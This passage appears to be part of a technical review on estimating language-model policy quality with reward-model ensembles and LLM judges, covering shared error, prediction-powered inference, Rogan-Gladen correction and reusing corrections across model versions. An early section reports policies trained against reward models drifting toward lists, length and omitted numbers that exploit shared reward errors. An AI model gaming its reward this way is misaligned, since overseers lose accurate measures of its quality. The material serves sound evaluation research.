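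The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained to judge responses, as one would expect if errors in the features matter more than errors in the last layer. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

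The calibration error was typically below 0.10, which is reassuring about predictions for individual pairs but doesn't establish that an interval for a policy's value would have the right coverage. The researchers checked predictions against preference labels, so a bias that the labels share with the training data wouldn't count as an error. Intervals for single responses also leave out the correlation between errors on different responses. The widths partly reflect the researchers' choice to multiply the spread by 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

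### Errors that every member makes

The main objection to using disagreement as a measure of error is that all the members may be wrong in the same way. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found this even in ensembles whose five members were pretrained separately. They trained policies to get high rewards from each member and from the ensemble's average, and observed how the responses changed.

Training an assistant for helpfulness raised the share of its answers written as lists to roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the human preference data and were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Training for summary quality doubled the length of both the summaries and their longest copied passage. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary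 that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so the reward models had learned real patterns but extended them much too far. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members agreed because ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, though they can be good at estimating it for close decisions among familiar inputs. Training a policy moves its responses away from the familiar inputs, and all the members may then extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

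Gleave and Irving (2022) studied ensembles of language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error, and using it to decide which comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. Later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation but also show that separate pretraining isn't enough.

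### The arithmetic of shared error

Afrin and Shihab split each member's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$, with the two parts independent and each averaging zero. For $J$ members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spread}^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Error that all members of an ensemble share affects their average but not the spread among them. Suppose five members estimate the difference between two policies with a shared error of 0.3 and an individual error of 0.1 (both standard deviations). The spread is typically $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.01} = 0.09$, while the average is typically wrong by $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.002} = 0.30$.

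| Members | Shared error | Individual error | Typical spread | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

If the errors are normally distributed and the evaluator uses 0.1 as the standard error, the nominal 95% interval contains the true difference only about 48% of the time. Dividing 0.1 by $\sqrt{5}$ reduces coverage to about 23%. Using a hundred members would barely improve the estimate. The ensemble in the bottom row has three times as much disagreement as the one in the top row but less than half the error, because its members' errors are independent and largely cancel. An evaluator who picked whichever of these two ensembles had less disagreement would pick the one with more error.

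Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal the shared error. Suppose every member scores answers with headings half a point too high. The scores would be the same if the members were accurate and those answers really were half a point better. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

In their tests with real reward models, four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The members may be somewhat more independent than this, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like an error shared by all the members. Scores from two such judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended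 prompts, so a stronger AI judge is a poor substitute for a trusted label on open-ended tasks.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as independent draws from one training process. They consider the best policy a developer could train against the members' average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They prove that as the number of members $n$ grows, this policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the *expected reward*, the average over all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A similar argument applies to evaluation, where the ensemble's average score for a policy approaches the policy's score under the expected reward.

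The expected reward equals the true reward only if the training process's errors average out to zero for every response. Biased annotators violate this condition, and so does a pretrained model that lacks an important feature. If only the seed varies between training runs, even unbiased annotators aren't enough, because every run repeats the sampling error in the same preference data. Adding members then brings the ensemble's score closer to the wrong value.

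### Disagreement as a warning

Ensembles are still useful because two reward models that disagree about which policy is better can't both be right. Disagreement is therefore evidence of error, even when agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. After the arbitrary constants are removed, the spread gives a rough lower bound on the uncertainty. This bound is the spread divided by $\sqrt{K}$ for an average over $K$ seeds, and the whole spread for a single member or a bootstrap ensemble.

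Averaging also removes some real error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the summaries picked by their largest ensembles with separate pretraining beat the original policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems, whose answers they could check exactly. Averaging all five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. More elaborate methods, such as subtracting a penalty for disagreement, did no measurably better than the plain average.

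Disagreement can also show that a policy's responses have moved beyond what the preference data covers. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, reward models agreed less about how to rank its responses, especially when the policy was allowed to move far from the original one. Accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs couldn't have revealed this. An evaluator could therefore compare the spread of scores on a new policy's responses with the spread on responses like those in the preference data, and send responses with unusually high disagreement to an expert.

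When comparing two policies, the most informative result is the score difference between them under each ensemble member. In the example with five seeds, four members scored A higher and one scored B higher, so A's lead depends partly on randomness in training. Even if all five had scored A higher, the lead could still have come from a preference for long answers that they had all learned from the same annotators.

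## How can a small set of trusted labels correct the estimate?

Evidence from outside an ensemble can reveal an error that all its members share, and the most direct evidence is a trusted label on the policy's own responses. According to Landesberg and Narayan, evaluators commonly collect a few such labels, check that the judge's scores correlate with them, and then use the scores uncorrected. But evaluators can also use these labels to correct the average score and calculate a standard error that accounts for the judge's mistakes.

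### The augmented estimate

An evaluator can estimate the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, and therefore the error in the plug-in estimate, from a sample. The evaluator scores all $n$ responses with the learned reward, picks $m$ of them at random, and asks an expert to rate those. The *residual* of a labelled response is its trusted rating minus its learned score. The *augmented estimate* is the average score plus the average residual:

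$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r_i \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in L} (r_j - \hat r_j)$$

Here $L$ is the set of labelled responses. If the reward model is frozen, the average score has expected value $S(\pi)$ and the average residual has expected value $V(\pi) - S(\pi)$, so their sum has expected value $V(\pi)$, the policy value.

Suppose a reward model scores 5,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Experts rate 250 of them on the same scale. Their ratings are 0.06 lower than the scores on average, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.30. The augmented estimate is then $0.70 - 0.06 = 0.64$, with a standard error of

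$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{5000} + \frac{0.30^2}{250}} = \sqrt{0.0000125 + 0.00036} \approx 0.019$$

The usual error bar includes only the first term. It gives a standard error of 0.0035 and a 95% interval from 0.693 to 0.707, which lies entirely above the corrected interval of 0.60 to 0.68. (The labelled responses appear in both averages, but allowing for that changes the standard error only in the fifth decimal place.)

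The evaluator could also ignore the reward model's scores and average the 250 expert ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error of this average is about 0.025. Using the scores as well makes the 250 ratings as informative as about 430 would be on their own.

The labels account for 97% of the remaining variance. Scoring another 5,000 responses would leave the standard error at 0.019, while raising the number of labels to 1,000 would reduce it to 0.010.

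To compare two policies, the evaluator labels both policies' responses to the same prompts and averages the differences in their residuals. In the running example, the learned reward wrongly puts A ahead of B by 0.03. The residual differences average −0.13, so the corrected estimate is centred on the true difference of −0.10. If experts label both responses to 250 of the 2,000 prompts, and the residual differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.034. The interval is typically about −0.10 ± 0.07, which puts B ahead.

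Trusted ratings also supply the zero point that preference training leaves open, so the corrected estimate can support claims about a policy's absolute level.

### Why the reward error drops out

Suppose 40% of the responses contain headings, and a change to the reward model adds 0.10 to the score of each of these. The average score rises by 0.04. The residuals of labelled responses with headings fall by 0.10, so the average residual falls by about 0.04 and the estimate barely changes. If 44% of the labelled responses have headings, the average residual falls by 0.044 and the estimate falls by 0.004. Such chance differences are zero on average and shrink as the number of labels grows.

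In two-step estimation, a change in a reward weight moves the two averages by equal and opposite amounts, so $G_w$ is zero and the standard error needs no extra first-step term. This holds even if the reward model's errors are large. A bad reward model makes the residuals more scattered, which widens the interval but doesn't shift its centre.

The evaluator has to compute the residuals on labels that weren't used to fit the reward. For example, many regression methods make the residuals on their own training data average zero. If the evaluator adjusted the scores with such a method and then computed the residuals on the same labels, the correction would always be zero. Landesberg and Narayan avoid this by dividing the labels into folds and computing each residual from a model fitted on the other folds.

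The choice of responses to label matters too. Suppose half the responses are long, with an average residual of −0.10, and half are short, with an average of −0.02. If the experts label long responses three times as often, the plain average residual is −0.08 instead of −0.06. This is easy to fix if the evaluator set the labelling probabilities, because each residual can be divided by its own:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r_i + \frac{L_i}{e_i}\,(r_i - \hat r_i)\Big]$$

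$L_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is labeled and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is the probability that it is labeled. If the labels come from users who chose to complain, nobody knows these probabilities and the correction may be very inaccurate.

Statisticians call an estimator of this form *doubly robust*, because in large samples it gives the right answer if either the reward model or the labelling probabilities are right. An evaluator who uses a random number generator to choose which responses to label knows those probabilities exactly, so in large samples the estimate is right however wrong the reward model is.

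The standard error is less reliable when large mistakes are rare. If a judge gets 1% of responses wrong, a random set of 250 labels has an 8% chance of containing none of the mistakes. All the residuals are then zero, and the interval shrinks back to the usual one. The method also assumes the labels are correct. Random inconsistency among the experts only adds to the spread, but if they share the judge's bias toward long answers, the corrected estimate keeps it.

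### Prediction-powered inference

This correction is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a general way to combine many predictions with a few true measurements. The standard version averages the scores over only the unlabelled responses, which makes little difference when there are many unlabelled responses. Chaganty, Mussman and Liang had proposed essentially the same method for language evaluation in 2018. Dorner and colleagues recount that it improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time.

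Evaluators have since extended prediction-powered inference to more complicated measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to search results, where people label single documents but the metric describes the whole list returned for a query.

With a weak judge, plain PPI can do worse than the labels alone. Suppose the scores in the example had a correlation of only 0.1 with the expert ratings. The residuals would then have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the standard error would be 0.029 instead of the 0.025 from averaging the labels. A later version called PPI++ therefore multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$:

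$$\hat V_\lambda = \bar r_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat r}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{\hat r}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the scores, and $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI. The best value is the covariance of scores and ratings divided by $(1 + m/n)$ times the variance of the scores, where $n$ now counts only the unlabelled responses. With this value, the estimate's variance is never larger than it would be using the labels alone. For the weak judge, $\lambda$ is about 0.15. In the original example it is about 1, so tuning it would gain nothing.

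Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* how to get the smallest possible large-sample variance from the judge's output. The evaluator first uses the labels to learn the average trusted rating for each judge score, replaces every score with that rating, and then applies the augmented formula. On a scale from 1 to 5, for instance, a 5 may be far better than a 4 while a 2 is hardly better than a 1, and multiplying all the scores by a single $\lambda$ can't capture these uneven gaps. In their simulation of such a case, the intervals from PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator all had the right coverage, but the efficient estimator's were the narrowest.

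### Yes-or-no judges

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the test's errors in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI judges that pass or fail each response.

The correction uses two properties of the judge. Its *sensitivity* $p$ is the share of truly good responses that it passes, and its *specificity* $q$ is the share of truly bad responses that it fails. If a share $b$ of the policy's responses is good, the judge's pass rate is

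$$S = p\,b + (1-q)(1-b) = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$b = \frac{S + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

The safety judge discussed earlier passes 95% of safe responses and fails 80% of unsafe ones. It passed 65% of one policy's responses, so the corrected share of safe responses is $(0.65 + 0.80 - 1)/0.75 = 0.60$. The better policy's pass rate of 87.5% corrects to 0.90. Both results match the true shares. Without the correction, the pass rate overstates the safety of any policy that is less than 80% safe and understates it above that level.

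The denominator $J = p + q - 1$ is *Youden's J*, which measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often. Since the correction divides by $J$, it magnifies any error in the pass rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when $J$ is 0.75, and 5 points when $J$ is 0.2.

Lee and colleagues give the variance when the evaluator has estimated $p$ from $m_1$ good responses and $q$ from $m_0$ bad ones:

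$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{S(1-S)}{n} + \frac{(1-b)^2\,q(1-q)}{m_0} + \frac{b^2\,p(1-p)}{m_1}\right]$$

The three terms in brackets are the uncertainty in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Halving $J$ quadruples the effect of each. The table gives standard errors for a policy whose responses are 60% safe, using 5,000 judged responses and 250 randomly chosen responses with trusted labels, 150 safe and 100 unsafe. The stronger judge is the one described above. The weaker one passes 70% of safe responses and fails 60% of unsafe ones.

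| Method | Stronger judge (J = 0.75) | Weaker judge (J = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.027 | 0.102 |
| PPI | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | 0.020 | 0.030 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen standard error is more than three times as large as it would be without the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 150 of 250 randomly chosen responses were safe.

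For a yes-or-no judge, the efficient estimator is an average of the truly safe shares among passed and failed responses, weighted by the fraction of responses in each group. The stronger judge passes 65% of responses, of which 87.7% are truly safe, and fails 35%, of which 8.6% are truly safe, so the estimate is $0.65 \times 0.877 + 0.35 \times 0.086 = 0.60$. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator is equivalent to optimally tuned PPI++ and to a maximum-likelihood fit of $b$, $p$ and $q$ together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses maximum likelihood, but constrains the fit and can let the judge's error rates differ between kinds of response.

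Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pair, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as trusted labels and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Coverage of the uncorrected 90% intervals fell to zero in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The efficient methods had close to 90% coverage, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The textbook formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 for the same labels alone. Using the judges, whose $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seems to have saved no labels.

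Lee and colleagues also work out when Rogan-Gladen does better than using the same labels for a direct estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, $J$ must be above 0.71 for Rogan-Gladen to do better, even with unlimited judged responses. This means the judge has to be right about 85% of the time on both good and bad responses. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met this threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

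Their case for Rogan-Gladen is that it tolerates labels from a different mix of good and bad responses. Suppose the 250 labels came from an older batch that was only 40% safe. The stronger judge overstates safety by 10 points on that batch but by only 5 on the new one, so PPI would subtract too much and report 55% instead of 60%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the difference on a test set where about half the answers were good. When only 30% of the labelled answers were good, their own method, which calibrates the scores, was 0.14 too low, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. An evaluator who labels a random sample of the responses under test doesn't need this protection. (Whether error rates stay the same from one policy to another is a separate matter.)

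Low values of $J$ are common enough to matter. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers that Gemma 3 12B gave to exam questions. The judge's $J$ was 0.40 in maths but 0.09 in biology, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler advises evaluators to report $J$ with its interval and to treat corrected estimates with more caution when $J$ is low. PPI++ loses precision more gradually than Rogan-Gladen as $J$ falls, but it can't improve an estimate using grades that carry no information.

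### A test with five policies

Landesberg and Narayan ran the largest test of the augmented estimate on open-ended responses. They collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from five policies:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model
- Llama instructed to give unhelpful, confusing answers

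GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. No human rated the responses, so the test shows how well the method recovers GPT-5's average score from a sample of its scores, but not whether those scores match human judgement.

The researchers fitted an increasing curve that translates the judge's scores into GPT-5's, optionally accounting for response length, and then averaged the translated scores. The table shows how often various 95% intervals contained the true average of GPT-5's scores. It excludes the unhelpful policy, for which the translation failed.

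| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores, usual standard error | 0% |
| Translated scores, curve treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Translated scores, jackknife | 70–89% |
| Augmented estimate, bootstrap | about 95% |

The jackknife accounts for the variance from fitting the curve to few labels, and the augmented estimate also removes the bias left by the fit. Across samples of 250 to 2,500 prompts, with GPT-5 labels for 5% or 25% of them, coverage of the bootstrap intervals ranged from 93% to 99%. It was 93% or 94% in the smallest setting, which had only about a dozen labels.

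Raw scores did much better at ranking, putting 91% of the policy pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for translated scores that accounted for length. But four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which was easy to place last, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the scores can rank two good policies.

The paper gives two different sets of figures for the share of total variance that comes from fitting the curve. In the text, the share is over 50% when 5% of responses have labels and 0% when all of them do. In a chart for samples of 1,000 prompts, the shares are about 90% and 30%. The chart's two numbers are consistent with each other. At 90%, fitting the curve contributes nine times as much variance as sampling the prompts. With 20 times as many labels, its contribution should fall to 0.45 times the variance from sampling the prompts, or 31% of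 the total. The text's 0% seems to apply to an evaluator who simply averages the labels, whereas the chart's 30% applies to one who still fits a curve.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Coverage was about 96% for both, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals were nine times as wide. This is partly because $J$ was low, at about 0.41, and partly because Rogan-Gladen reduces each score to a yes or no, so a judgment with 51% confidence counts the same as one with 99%.

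### Correction from logged preferences

Sometimes the only human judgements available are comparisons between responses from an earlier policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use these comparisons to estimate how often people would prefer a new policy $\pi$ to the earlier one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Each record $i$ has a prompt $x_i$, two responses $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ from the earlier policy, and a choice $z_i$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response. A preference model $\hat g$ predicts the chance of that choice. The plug-in estimate lets the new policy answer the same prompts and uses $\hat g$ to predict how often its answers would beat the old ones. The correction adds the average over records of

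$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[w(y_i^{(1)}) - w(y_i^{(2)})\big]\,\big[z_i - \hat g(x_i, y_i^{(1)}, y_i^{(2)})\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_i)}$$

The right-hand bracket is the preference model's residual. The weight $w$ is the new policy's probability of giving a response divided by the earlier policy's. Suppose the preference model gave the first response a 60% chance of being chosen and the annotator chose it, so the residual is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If the new policy is three times as likely as the earlier one to give that response and half as likely to give the other, the record contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0.5)(0.4) = 0.5$. The estimate goes up because the preference model underrated a kind of response that the new policy gives more often.

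The weights serve the same role as the labelling probabilities, but the evaluator often has to estimate the weights. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is on the order of the error in the preference model multiplied by the error in the estimated earlier policy. If both errors are about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. The preference model doesn't have to follow Bradley-Terry.

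They tested this on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of the annotators. The new policy's true win rate was 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the earlier policy by substituting a model without the right training. When both were spoiled, the estimate's error was large and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. With either one intact, the error fell substantially, and with both intact it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

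The theory requires the weights to have an upper limit, which is a strong condition for long texts. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the policy that differed from the original only in its random seed should have had weights of exactly 1. The computed weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of logged responses. For the other policies, it was less than 1%. Adding the logged data to fresh, calibrated responses didn't improve the rankings. An evaluator who can run the new policy should therefore usually generate new responses and have experts label some of them.

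### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any correction of this kind can save with pass-or-fail scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then $m$ labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels on their own. The limit applies to every unbiased estimator that labels responses at random and treats the judge as a black box. With a correlation of 0.7, the saving is at most a factor of about two.

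They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is between 50% and the policy's true score. A judge that is right 85% of the time can therefore at best double the effective number of labels for a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. The condition is most likely to hold when developers evaluate their newest model with an older one, as they often do. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises to a factor of four.

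A judge with high agreement does not necessarily reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If 95% of a policy's responses are good and the judge passes 95% of responses at random, it agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and has no bias. But its verdicts contain no information about which responses are good, so the evaluator gains nothing by using it.

The limit is especially low for policies that rarely fail. With the stronger safety judge, labels are worth up to 2.5 times as much for a policy that is 60% safe, 1.9 times for one that is 90% safe, and 1.2 times for one that is 98% safe. As unsafe responses become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's failing verdicts.

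Actual savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were usually below the factor of two. On the MMLU exam, yes-or-no judging exceeded it only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability the judge gave to each answer helped a little. With this method and Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, reports a similar result. GPT-4o-mini passed so many bad answers that even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels.

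An evaluator can reduce the number of trusted labels further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or by accepting some bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) accepts some bias by assuming that human preferences follow patterns found in the scores of many AI judges, which lets it rank responses or models from a few human comparisons. With 20 items and a single shared pattern, the human comparisons determine only one number instead of 19, which cuts the expected excess prediction loss to about a nineteenth if the assumption is true. If it is false, some error remains however many comparisons people make, and with enough comparisons the human data alone are more accurate. *DIAL* therefore uses the human comparisons to determine how heavily to rely on the judges.

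## When can a correction learned on one policy be used for another?

Trusted labels are expensive, and developers change their models often. A team that paid experts to label 250 responses from last month's model will want to reuse the correction learned from those labels on this month's model. It can if the correction *transports*, meaning that it is right on average for the new policy's responses.

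Let $f(x,y)$ be the corrected score, for example the judge's score minus the average amount by which it overrated the old policy. The residual is again the trusted rating minus this score, and the condition for transport is that its mean is zero under the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y) - f(x,y)\,] = 0$$

The corrected score can be wrong about individual responses as long as the errors average to zero across the policy's responses. To compare two policies, the average error only has to be the same for both, because it then cancels in the difference.

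### Same prompts, different answers

A correction learned on one model can fail on another even when the prompts and the judge stay the same. Suppose a judge overrates answers with headings by 0.10 and scores all other answers correctly. The old model uses headings in 40% of its answers, so the correction learned on it subtracts 0.04. The new model uses them in 90%, so the judge overrates its answers by 0.09 on average, and the corrected score is still 0.05 too high.

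Hiding the policy's name from the judge doesn't prevent this. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that produces more of these long runs will tend to look worse than it is.

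*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes a customer-service test in which one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the test's own reward.

### Why reuse looks safe, and how it goes wrong

A correction learned on one policy can be reused for another if the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is truly good, as Lee and colleagues explicitly assume for a pass-or-fail judge. The judge's sensitivity $p$ and specificity $q$ are then the same for every policy, so an evaluator could measure them once and use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the pass rates of any number of later policies without collecting more labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the error rates also depend on length, style or the type of prompt.

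Suppose the evaluator has labels for policy B only and uses B's error rates to correct policy A. Let $b_A$ be the share of A's responses that are truly good. A's pass rate then differs from the one that B's error rates would produce by

$$\delta = b_A\,(p_A - p_B) - (1-b_A)(q_A - q_B)$$

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by $J_B = p_B + q_B - 1$, so it divides this discrepancy too:

$$\hat b_A - b_A = \frac{\delta}{J_B}$$

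With enough data, the estimate for B is correct, so the whole error goes into the comparison.

The safety judge from before passes 95% of safe responses and fails 80% of unsafe ones, so $J$ is 0.75. Policy A is 90% safe, but because of its style, the judge passes only 90% of its safe responses. Then $\delta$ is $0.9 \times (-0.05) = -0.045$, and the corrected estimate is 84%, which is 6 points too low. With a weaker judge whose $J$ is 0.3, the same 5-point drop in sensitivity would make the estimate 15 points too low.

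Fiedler shows that PPI++ also requires this magnification. When the labels come from another policy, PPI++ must multiply the judge's scores by $1/J$ to be unbiased, even if the judge's error rates are the same on both policies. This makes it equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Reuse can still be better than no correction, because it undoes the shrinking of gaps that even a judge with stable error rates causes. Li writes the error in the uncorrected comparison as

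$$\delta - (1-J_B)(b_A - b_B)$$

If B is 60% safe, A's true lead is 30 points. Its lead is 18 points in the judge's raw pass rates and 24 in the corrected ones, so correcting helps. If B is 88% safe, A's true lead is 2 points, but A is 3 points behind in the raw pass rates and 4 points behind in the corrected ones. Reuse is therefore most dangerous when two policies are close in quality, as successive versions of a model often are.

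Li measured the effect on coding agents that fix real software bugs, using each project's own tests as the standard. Across 20 pairs of agent versions and three judges, correcting the new version with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this increase may be noise, because the correction also divides sampling error in the estimated error rates by $J$.

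Across eight configurations of another coding agent, the judges also accepted a larger share of failed fixes when the agent was more capable, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. This is probably because a better agent's failures look more like successes. If the pattern holds generally, a correction that uses error rates measured on an old version will tend to overestimate the success rate of a more capable new one, unless the judge also recognises a smaller share of the new version's successes.

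### A wrong answer with a narrow interval

Fiedler first studied shared correction in simulations where two models differed in true accuracy by 0.05 and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. In one set of runs, $J$ was always 0.05 higher for the second model, while its level for the first varied. Shared correction's interval coverage was too low even when $J$ was moderate, and got worse as $J$ fell. In the other set, $J$ was 0.3 for the first model and the difference in $J$ grew from zero. By the time the difference reached 0.3, shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than no correction. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to the intended coverage throughout.

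Under the formula, a small difference in sensitivity and specificity can matter. If $J$ is 0.3 for the labelled model and 0.35 for the other, with the difference split equally between sensitivity and specificity, and the other model is right 80% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 0.05 too high. This error is as large as the gap between the two simulated models.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, using its answer key as ground truth. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler took labels from a random third of the questions and tested on the rest. For shared correction, Fiedler used labels for Qwen alone, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labelling budget. The table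 gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals.

| Subject and judge | True gap | No correction | Shared correction | PPI++ with both models' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
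| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.003 | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was actually better, but both judges scored it lower. Shared correction made this false gap much larger, with intervals far from zero. Mistral Large had approved 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. At these error rates, the formula predicts that shared correction would underestimate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 0.46. The actual estimate was 0.24, compared with a true accuracy of 0.77.

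With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (interval 0.13 to 0.46), and with Gemma 4 it was 0.35 lower. These differences were a clear warning, but an evaluator who had labelled only Qwen's answers couldn't have seen them.

PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 above Qwen but overestimated the gap, putting them at about 0.81 and 0.66, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 on the test questions. The way the questions were split probably explains most of the overestimate. When a judge's verdicts carry little information, PPI++ returns roughly the average of the labels, and Gemma 3 seems to have done better on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest. Applying Rogan-Gladen separately to each model, with twice as many labels, gave an estimate near zero for Mistral Large, but the interval ran from −0.64 to +0.53.

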